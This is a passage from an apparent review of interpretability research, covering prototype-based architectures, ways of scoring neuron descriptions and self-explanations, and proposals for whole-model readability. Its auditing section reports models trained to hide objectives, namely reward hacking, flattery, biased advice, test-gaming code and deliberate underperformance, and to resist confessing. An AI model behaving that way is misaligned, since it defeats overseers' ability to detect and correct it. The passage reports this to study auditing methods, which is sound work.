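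The result shows where the model's abilities in a subject are located, but not how they work. Each expert still contains many unlabelled neurons, and the router's choices remain unexplained. Shared pools might even make narrowly specialised experts less likely to form. For example, an expert that closes brackets would be useful in mathematics, code and bibliographies, so it would have to belong to many pools, or several experts would have to learn the same skill.

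Another approach is to make the experts much smaller. Gao and colleagues describe two designs, MONET and MxD, that build hundreds of thousands of tiny experts from a compact set of weights, so that each can specialise in one feature. Small experts should be easier to name, but the router must choose among far more of them, and training can leave many almost unused.

### Channels in place of attention

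*Prototype Transformer* (2026), by Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer, which carry all information between tokens. Each channel has a prototype, a learned list of numbers that controls what goes in and out.

1. A write gate compares each earlier token with the 32 prototypes and divides the token's contribution among the channels, in shares that add up to one.
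2. Each channel keeps a weighted average of what it has received, with less weight on older tokens.
3. A read gate compares the current token with the prototypes to set how much it takes from each channel.

Each channel learns its own discount β, which multiplies a token's weight once for each position further back. The weight halves every −ln 2 / ln β tokens. This half-life is about five tokens when β is 0.87. A channel with a half-life of five tokens responded to word pairs such as "in the", and one with a half-life of 12 responded to expressions such as "from … to …". Channels with shorter half-lives tended to respond to more repetitive sets of words, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22).

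The averaging favours specialised channels, because a channel that collected both words about women and words about New Zealand would average the two together. But the largest model has only 384 channels, 32 in each of 12 layers, to carry forward all the information it uses from earlier text, so many channels probably have to serve several purposes.

The researchers used GPT-5.1 to judge how well the channels had specialised. For each prototype, it read the ten text sequences that activated the prototype most, counted the unrelated themes, and scored from 1 to 10 how clearly the main theme stood out. The researchers ran the same test on a conventional transformer trained on the same text.

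| Units | Unrelated themes | Clarity of main theme |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Autoencoder latents with the most variable activity | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random sentences | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Prototypes did best, but a typical one still had about four themes. Yordanov and colleagues say that picking the most variable latents favours the autoencoder. It could also put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, since very active latents may be among the least specific.

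The researchers also switched off individual channels. In a sentence about inequalities in sport, blocking the "female" channel lowered the probability of "women" by 17%, from 3.2% to about 2.7%, while blocking the "male" channel raised it by 17%. The researchers chose this sentence because it activated the "female" prototype most strongly. In the other four sentences they report for "women", blocking the "female" channel changed the probability by between −2.3% and +3.5%, and the changes averaged close to zero.

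The evidence for a "New Zealand" channel is better. Blocking it made "Zealand" less likely in all four test sentences, by 10% on average. For COVID, the researchers found a matching prototype in each of three training runs, but blocking it had inconsistent effects. In one run, it lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another. A label such as "COVID" therefore describes what enters the channel better than it predicts the effect of blocking the channel.

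The prototype model had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for the conventional transformer. It also made poor use of long texts. When the researchers doubled the context of their small models from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the transformer's perplexity fell from 62.7 to 61.9, but the prototype model's rose from 80.7 to 83.0. The narrow channels that encourage specialisation also limit how much information the model can carry forward. In return, its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, and it ran faster than the transformer on texts of about 32,000 tokens or more.

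A person can see how much each token wrote to a channel and how much a later token read from it. But the numbers passed through the channel have no labels, and the feed-forward layers are the same as in an ordinary transformer. Those layers and the residual stream can also carry a concept, which may be why removing the concept's channel often makes little difference.

### Predictions built from training neighbourhoods

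In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, from Harvard and Guide Labs, use the word "prototype" for something closer to a typical example. Their design, PRISM, leaves the transformer's layers alone and changes only the output. It compares the final state *z* with thousands of prototypes and keeps the *k* most similar. Each of these gets an activation *a* equal to its cosine similarity with *z*, or zero if the similarity is negative. The logits are then

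logits = W(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₖpₖ) + W r

where the *p*s are the prototypes, W is the unembedding table and *r* is whatever part of *z* the prototypes miss. As in Steerling-8B, this residual makes the split exact by definition.

One of their models, trained on children's stories, continued "it can be fixed with a little" with words such as "help", "bit" and "love". A prototype for set phrases supplied most of the support for "bit". Two others, for practical action and social support, favoured "help", and a fourth favoured "love", "care" and "effort". The model can only add prototypes, not subtract them, but a prototype can still lower some tokens' logits. A person can also look up the training passages whose final states lie closest to each prototype.

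Training adds three terms to the usual prediction error. One penalises a large residual, one pulls each prototype towards the nearest token state in the current batch, and one pulls each token state towards its nearest prototype. Without the last two, the prototypes would be an ordinary learned dictionary, whose directions need not resemble any real text. Adding those two terms raised the loss only from 1.244 to 1.251 and moved the correct token from about 62nd to 15th on the lists of tokens that its prototypes promote. When the next word was "cake", the prototype that contributed most promoted "cake" and "pastry" with the two terms, but "tiger" and "gorilla" without them.

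The residual still matters. Removing it raised the loss by 0.64, which roughly halves the probability of the correct token on a geometric average, though removing the prototypes did far more damage. Designers can shrink this unexplained part by activating more prototypes, but the explanation becomes longer and vaguer. With 64 active prototypes instead of 16, removing the residual raised the loss by only 0.20, and the correct token fell to about 43rd on the prototypes' lists.

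Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary GPT-style models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Weights and training text | GPT-style | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.7 | 47.3 |

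PRISM was worse at predicting text in all five comparisons, and on Nemotron-CC it needed five times as much text to match the ordinary model. Its tie at 1.6 billion weights cannot be attributed to size alone, because that run used 32 active prototypes out of 16,384, while the smaller models used 256 out of 8,192. An explanation with 256 parts for every token would be tedious to read.

### Suppressing prototypes and tracing them to data

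To test whether prototypes give control over behaviour, Ley and colleagues flagged 86 of the 16,384 because the tokens they promote matched a list of sexual keywords. They then subtracted five times each flagged prototype's contribution, which lowered a judge model's average score for sexual content from 0.67 to 0.15 out of 2, with almost no change in text quality. They describe this as effectively removing the influence of some of the training data, but subtracting each contribution once would have cancelled it. Subtracting more pushed the model away from sexual content, so the result does not show how much the prototypes had contributed to it.

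Prototypes also reduce the computation needed to estimate which training examples influenced a prediction. The usual methods estimate how the prediction would change if an example counted slightly more in training, which involves all the model's weights. PRISM accounts only for changes to the prototypes, and it can store each training token's few active prototypes in advance. On a small model, PRISM was 470 times faster than a standard method and ranked many of the same examples highly. The standard method is also an approximation, so the overlap doesn't prove that either is right. PRISM's estimate also omits an example's effect on the earlier layers, and Ley and colleagues say that studies with full retraining are still needed.

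Those earlier layers determine which prototypes become active, and training with prototypes affects the layers to some extent. In the late layers of a small PRISM model, similar states tended to lead to the same prototypes, much more than in an ordinary model. Adding prototypes to an already trained model worked less well because the prototypes stayed far from real token states.

Ley and colleagues suggest also putting prototypes inside the transformer's layers, so that a person could trace an output prototype back to earlier ones. Each layer would then presumably need its own residual, and the unexplained parts would compound as they do in attribution graphs. If each layer were 95% explained, a path through all 48 layers of the largest model would be only about 9% explained.

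## Scoring descriptions against behaviour and known answers

A label such as "France" on a concept or "New Zealand" on a channel is a testable claim. Researchers usually have a judge model test it, and the meaning of the score depends on the task and passages they choose.

### Predicting activations from a description

Simulation scoring dates from 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and asked for a short description of what activated it. Working from the description alone, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at every token of a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activations *a*:

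r = average of (a − mean a)(p − mean p) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of p)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

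A bad description can still score highly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "the word 'stop'" scored well. Suppose a test has 100 tokens and the neuron is fully active on five of them. If "stop" appears only in those five places, the description predicts every activation and scores 1. If "stop" also appears in five other places, the score falls to 0.69, and if it appears in fifteen others, the score falls to 0.46. Tests have commonly combined the passages that most activate a neuron with random passages. The random passages seldom contain "stop", so these tests rarely reveal that a description is too broad.

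### Picking out the right passages

In detection scoring, the judge reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the unit. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated that this costs about $590 per 100,000 units with an open model as judge, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. The two kinds of score agreed about equally well with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60).

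A description's score depends heavily on the choice of inactive passages. Suppose a unit is active only on clauses in contracts, and one describer calls it "legal text" while another calls it "contract clauses". The judge sees 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones, which are either random or near misses, such as tax forms and court rulings. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages the judge accepts and the share of inactive ones it rejects.

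| Description | Active passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Near misses accepted | Score with random passages | Score with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | 95 | 2 | 80 | 0.965 | 0.575 |
| "Contract clauses" | 92 | 1 | 6 | 0.955 | 0.930 |

With random passages, the worse description comes out slightly ahead. With near misses, it does little better than the 0.5 that guessing would give.

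One way to find near misses is to look for passages that activate a similar unit but not the one under test. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes a score based on such passages, after finding that different units often share a description. Experts had labelled 722 autoencoder latents in two small models, and 82% shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covered 101 latents in 18 layers. The label may be true of all 101, since different layers can plausibly represent the same property, but a developer who reads that a model uses "the plural-noun feature" can't tell which latent to change.

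Researchers can also test a unit on newly written text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight latents whose descriptions scored above 0.9 but which did not activate on any of the new passages written to trigger them. This could happen if a latent described as "legal text" responded only to a single stock phrase in contracts. For three of the eight, the cause may instead be the new passages, which began immediately with the relevant words.

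A judge may also interpret words in the same way as the model that wrote the description. If both take "legal text" to mean contracts, the description will score well but mislead a person. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses models from two developers, Qwen and Mistral, and has each judge the other's descriptions on near misses as well as random passages. This removes the quirks of a single model, but not those that both models learned from similar training text, so it is also useful to compare some of the judgements with people's.

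### High scores without a description

Sometimes a high score is possible without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing, a variant of detection in which some tokens are marked and the judge says whether they fit the description. In tests from Neuronpedia on 500 latents in GPT-2 small, inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens and active ones 1.9. A rule that counted only the marks, and was given the number that inactive passages carried, scored 0.969, while language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

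The language models probably weren't counting marks, because removing this clue did not change the score of the one judge Chen tested without it. Chen also did not show that published rankings of units are wrong. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

A simple control is to repeat the test with descriptions that belong to other units. When Chen did this with passages cut at random points, one judge's simulation score was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with the wrong ones, so nearly all of the modest 0.33 depended on the description.

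### What activates a unit and what the unit does

All these tests concern what activates a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would get the same score in both cases, although removing the neuron would have different effects.

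*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separately tests whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its description and no others, and whether the described concept influences the model's behaviour through that neuron. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second.

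Some units are easier to describe by their effects on the output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation, although no simple input pattern explained when it was active. To score such descriptions, they strengthen a latent while the model writes and measure how much more likely a judge finds the description after reading the altered text. They compare interventions of equal strength because a very strong one could make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe but is weak evidence of the latent's normal role. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A developer who wants to detect a concept and one who wants to change the model's output may therefore need different descriptions, and perhaps different units.

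### AxBench and a partial reversal

*AxBench* (2025) tests detection and steering on the same set of concepts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at both. No method that steered by changing activations did better than asking for the concept in the prompt. One strong baseline for detection was the difference between the average activation on texts with the concept and the average on texts without it.

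These results helped turn researchers away from autoencoders, but part of the problem may have been how latents were chosen and labelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and relabel latents. Autoencoders then steered almost as well as the benchmark's LoRA reference, which trains a small set of extra weights for steering. A wrong description can therefore make a good direction look useless.

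The reversal applies only to steering, though, and it requires labels, when much of the appeal of autoencoders was that they needed none. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can also train a probe or compare averages, both of which take much less compute than training an autoencoder.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

A model's explanation of its own answer doesn't refer to a unit, so researchers test it as Mayne and colleagues did, by whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of such expectations that match the model's actual answers.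 Generality measures the variety of questions the explanation helps with, so an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question scores poorly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries seldom eat pork, but said pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision was unrelated to how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like would not necessarily make the explanations more predictive.

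Explanations may also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers before and after reading its explanations. The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

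When a language model stood in for the participants, its predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. The difference may be because the annotators in that earlier study had passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies. A gain measured using a model in place of people doesn't show that people would gain as much.

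The changed question must also test the explanation, not the reader's general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to guess what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. To avoid this, Mayne and colleagues use real cases that differ from the original in at most two respects, such as two patients of different ages.

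Even with suitable questions, an explanation can be useful for reasons unrelated to the model that wrote it. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), models answered questions about a passage, and a judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. When the judge read Llama-3-8B's written reasoning, the share of exactly correct predictions about Llama rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the share for other models by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain seems to come from information about the passage, for example that it never mentions the office a question asks about.

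The remaining quarter could reflect something specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues provide better evidence of this kind. They found that a model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. But a model could have learned an accurate summary of its habits without being able to report how it reached a particular answer.

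### Models with a known algorithm

Researchers can check an explanation more directly if they already know how the model works. To build such a model, they can compile a short program into a transformer, setting the weights by hand or by machine so that the network carries out the program's steps. They can also train a model so that it must use a chosen algorithm.

Suppose a compiled model checks brackets, and one of its neurons stores the number of brackets still open. The passages that activate it most contain deeply nested brackets, so a describer might write "text with many brackets". That description would score well on random passages. But the researchers know the correct description, so they can choose a test that distinguishes the two descriptions, such as "()()()()", which contains eight brackets but never has more than one open at a time.

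Known answers can also show that another measure is misleading. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, comparison with the circuit built into a small model showed the weakness of a method that had scored well for faithfulness.

A compiler that turns a known program into model weights can store each variable separately, which avoids superposition. A method that fails on a compiled model is clearly faulty, but one that succeeds may still fail on a model that learned its own algorithm, so such tests are better for rejecting methods than for approving them.

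### Hidden behaviours planted for auditors

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too small a sample to establish which tools were responsible for the auditors' success.

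*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools using 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, with an AI agent replacing the human auditors. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes only the given tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, either by imitating replies that did not reveal the behaviour or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

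The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the audit succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous, but it is the same for every tool. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, which the audited model then continued as plain text (58.0%), as if it were the user (53.2%), or from an opening that the helper had written for its reply (51.6%). These tools need more control than an ordinary chat window gives, but no access to internals such as activations.

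The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The table shows how much they changed the success rate, on average, compared with chat alone.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Penalty for confessing | −3.5 points |
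| Conversations | Imitation | About 0 |
| Conversations | Penalty for confessing | −3.8 points |

Results for individual models varied more than these averages suggest. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with the autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two prompting tools. No internal tool helped to expose the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Asking these models to write the user's next message helped, because they often wrote as a user who worked at Anthropic.

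An agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool provides it. On a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The success rates, like the results of Anthropic's audits with natural language autoencoders, therefore measure how well a particular agent uses a tool, not whether the tool's output is faithful. A more capable agent might get more from the same output.

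### Traces left by the planting

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural behaviour might be spread more widely. Some of the successful tools also seem to recover training data. Plain-text continuation succeeded in over 80% of attempts on document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour by predicting documents that described it. A model that learned the same behaviour through reinforcement learning would have no such documents to reproduce.

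The models that learned from conversations and were penalised for confessing are probably a better guide to harder cases. On these models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Good results on the easier models therefore give little reason to trust an audit of a model with an unknown problem.

The results also do not show that outside access is enough. In another 2025 game, which Sheshadri and colleagues also mention, auditors with only outside access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Simple methods that used the models' internals were not reliable either. Further training restored the hidden abilities, but it also improved models that were simply weak, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

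## Comparing whole models and deciding whether to redesign them

A designer choosing between two architectures needs to know which would give the more interpretable model, and by how much. The success rate of an audit depends on the auditor and on the planted behaviour. Most other scores apply only to a single neuron, circuit or explanation, but a few researchers have proposed scores that could apply to a whole model.

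### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim score a model by the share of its individual weights that have a short, accurate description. The description has to state at which tokens removing the weight changes the model's predictions.

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and record how much its probabilities change at each token.
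2. Take the tokens that together make up 90% of the change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Have a language model read these passages and write a small Python function that returns true wherever it expects the weight to matter. Repeat this to get 100 candidate functions.
4. Score each function and keep the best.

To score a function, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except at the tokens where the function returns true, and measure how much of the damage this avoids:

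recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only at those tokens − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − normal loss)

One weight in OpenAI's sparse code model has a function that returns true at the words "import" and "from". Removing the weight everywhere changes the loss by 0.00042, and keeping it only at these two words recovers essentially all of that change. A function passes if keeping the weight only where the function returns true recovers at least 75% of the change, keeping it only at the other tokens recovers at most 25%, and the function returns true for no more than half of the tokens.

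A function that returned true at random could recover only about half of the loss, so a function is unlikely to pass by luck. However, a function can pass and still be too broad. The 25% limit is meant to prevent this, but in the paper's printed examples, the two recoveries add up to roughly 100% (0.27 and 0.73 for one weight, 0.34 and 0.65 for another), so a function that meets the first condition will usually meet the second. If a weight matters only at "import", a function that returns true for every Python keyword would recover just as much and also pass. A pass shows that the description includes the tokens where the weight matters, but it is weaker evidence that the description excludes other tokens.

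### The shares that passed

The language model might describe quirks of the text it saw, so the researchers split each body of text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose the functions using one slice and scored them again on another. In the strictest count, they call a weight robust only if its average score on the other ten slices meets the threshold and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

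| Model | Original text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense), general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31%, which matches none of these columns. The robust figures are the ones to use. Drori's dense model scores more than half as high as the sparse one on the original text, but less than a sixth as high on the strictest count. The dense models' scores fall more because they are less stable. When the researchers change the sample of text, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persists in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia.

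Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. OpenAI's model differs from Pythia in training data as well as sparsity, and short functions that detect particular tokens are well suited to Python code. Even for Drori's pair, the researchers report a loss only for the sparse model. If it predicts text less well than the dense model, part of the difference in interpretability could be due to the sparse model having learned simpler rules.

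Sparsity also changes how much each weight affects the loss. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the strictest test. The dense models have very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia sample contained none. Small effects are harder to separate from noise, which could make dense models look less readable than they are. The researchers report the same ranking of the models when they compare only weights with similar effects, so differences in effect size do not explain the whole gap in readability.

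The scores probably understate how many weights have a clear role. One weight in OpenAI's model discourages a closing quotation mark while the text is still inside a string. The best function that could look only at the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark on its own could be opening or closing a string. Allowing functions to look back up to eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. Most of the functions test a single token, and few look at more than two or three. A weight that responds to any mention of a person would fail, because such a short function can't test for that. Larger models may have more weights like this, so their scores could fall even if a person would find the weights easy to understand.

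The score also depends on which language model writes the functions. Rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points among the four models the researchers tried, although the architectures ranked in the same order. Two laboratories could compare their scores only if they used the same model to write the functions, the same kind of function and similar text.

Describing weights can show more than describing neurons. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron is active on verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to those verbs, but others respond to "thought" and "believed" and lower its activation, a detail the label "speech verbs" would omit. However, the effects of 66 of the neuron's 86 nonzero input weights were too small to measure.

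Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a weight of zero is trivial to interpret, so people can account for most of the weights in a sparse model. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so a score that included them would start that high before anyone had described anything. The share of nonzero weights that people can describe is more informative, and it leaves a lot unexplained. It covers only a sample of feed-forward weights, and people describe when each weight matters but not what it does in those cases.

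### Proving how well a model performs

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure the quality of an explanation by how much computation a proof needs to guarantee a given accuracy, which should be less for a better explanation.

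They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough to try them all, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a model on every input proves its accuracy, but the proof is long.

The models work by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. Given one 41 and three 40s, the 41 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the attention, so the model should output 41.

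This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, a proof can assume the worst-case order and check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Other proofs use more of the explanation and check even less. The last column below shows the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained, roughly how many numbers it has to treat as arbitrary.

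| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the explanation is not quite right, and a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. A proof would therefore not validate a circuit that works only because pruning happened to remove something harmful, whereas an ordinary ablation might. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs used more understanding of the model. They also found some evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of a given length.

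To compare two architectures, a designer could fix the guarantee at, say, 95% and see which model needs the shorter proof. Gross and colleagues compared different proofs for one architecture, so nobody knows yet how well this would work. The result would also depend on the analyst, because a long proof could mean that the model is hard to understand or that nobody has found a shorter one.

A bigger obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1 and the model is nearly always right. But unless we can prove that the terms don't all point the same way, we have to allow for a total of 10, and then we can't guarantee that the model is right. Gross and colleagues found this problem in one-layer models, and it should get worse with each added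 layer.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends the method for any explanation of a model's mechanism, and cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who later used it. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns the worst performance consistent with both. The method needs a definition of good performance, which is easy to give for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. For a language model, researchers could use the loss, but a guarantee about average loss would not rule out rare and harmful behaviour.

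### Four questions about each measure

Circuit size and concept coverage can also serve as scores for a model. The table compares them with the two measures above.

| Measure | Can researchers use it on any architecture? | Does it test causes? | Does it cover the whole model? | Could training improve the score without making the model clearer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights described | Yes, but models that spread work over many weights score low | Yes, by removing each weight | No, only feed-forward weights, one at a time | Yes, if complicated work moves to the attention layers |
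| Proof length | In principle | Yes, and it assumes the worst about unexplained parts | Yes, for one defined task | Yes, if the model becomes easier for a computer to check but not for a person to read |
| Circuit size | Yes, if they count the same units | Yes, but pruning can create a circuit that the model doesn't use | No, only the chosen tasks | Yes, if only those tasks become simple |
| Concept coverage | No, the model needs a concept layer | Yes, for the last step | No, it covers every prediction but only the last step | Yes, if unnamed concepts fill the gaps |

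The last column matters most to a designer, because designers usually adjust an architecture many times to improve some score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train a model to have more interpretable weights. This might work, but it could also hide unreadable computation, as SoLU may have done. Proof length is the hardest of the four measures to game, because the proof's guarantee holds regardless of what the model was trained to optimize. It is also the furthest from being usable on a language model.

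Until that changes, a designer would do better to keep some measures out of training and use them only to compare models that were trained on the same text and have about the same loss. If a new design has smaller circuits and also a larger share of weights whose descriptions hold on new text, a flaw in one measure is unlikely to explain both improvements. Cammarata, at Goodfire, goes further and treats any single "cleanliness" score as a rough guide that nobody should optimise directly.

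### Proposals from five organisations

The main developers in this field disagree about whether models need a new design. Guide Labs, the maker of Steerling-8B, holds that developers must train explanations into a model. Its definition requires a named concept to be a variable the model computes with, and ordinary training doesn't label such variables. On this view, a company that waits until its model is finished can only guess what the variables mean.

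OpenAI's sparse-model researchers also change the training, but they doubt that anyone could train the most capable models this way. They would like to use a small model that people can read completely as a reference. Researchers could find a mechanism in the small model and then look for it in a large one, perhaps through bridges like those Gao and colleagues trained, but the reference would be much less useful if large models solve problems differently.

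In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from complete explanations as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says the team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It thinks researchers should judge every method, including attempts at full understanding, by results on such tasks. A designer who accepted this would compare two architectures by, for instance, how easy it is to find a hidden goal in each, and would not need a score for the whole model.

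The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for this. In 2024, it improved how accurately autoencoders copied activations, but it couldn't say how useful the smaller error was. It learned more by comparing autoencoder classifiers with ordinary probes, and found that the probes mostly did at least as well on unfamiliar data. The team acknowledges that a task can mislead too. A lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that deceives strategically.

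Anthropic announced a similar shift a year later, for reasons more to do with current models. Lindsey explains that investigations of harmful incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. Anthropic also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will shape a model's conduct. It needs to do this with the models it already has, so a new architecture would come too late.

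Goodfire shares the older goal of understanding whole networks, but doesn't think it requires new architectures or a second network to separate the features. Part of its case concerns the standard example of superposition, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019. A car feature in that circuit seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example. If ordinary neurons are interpretable, researchers can study them directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

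### The cost of a readable model

Much of the disagreement is about cost. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that research on models built to be readable has advanced, but they see no evidence that its methods will ever be affordable for the most capable models. OpenAI's figures for sparse weights support this view. At 100 to 1,000 times the compute, a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

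A concept layer adds far less overhead, and Guide Labs' scaling study suggests a small, roughly constant penalty. Steerling-8B came out two months after the DeepMind team's statement, so the statement can't have taken its results into account. But sparse weights make the steps inside the network easier to trace, while a concept layer divides up the final state and leaves the 32 layers before it unchanged. Nobody has shown that a method with low overhead at 8 billion weights can explain the steps inside. A comparison of matched large models, with and without a readable design, should therefore measure both the models' abilities and how well people can predict the effects of changing the models.

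If Goodfire is right, the question of what developers must give up for interpretability matters much less, because they would get readable units without giving anything up. They would still have to work out how the units combine.

### Partial explanations

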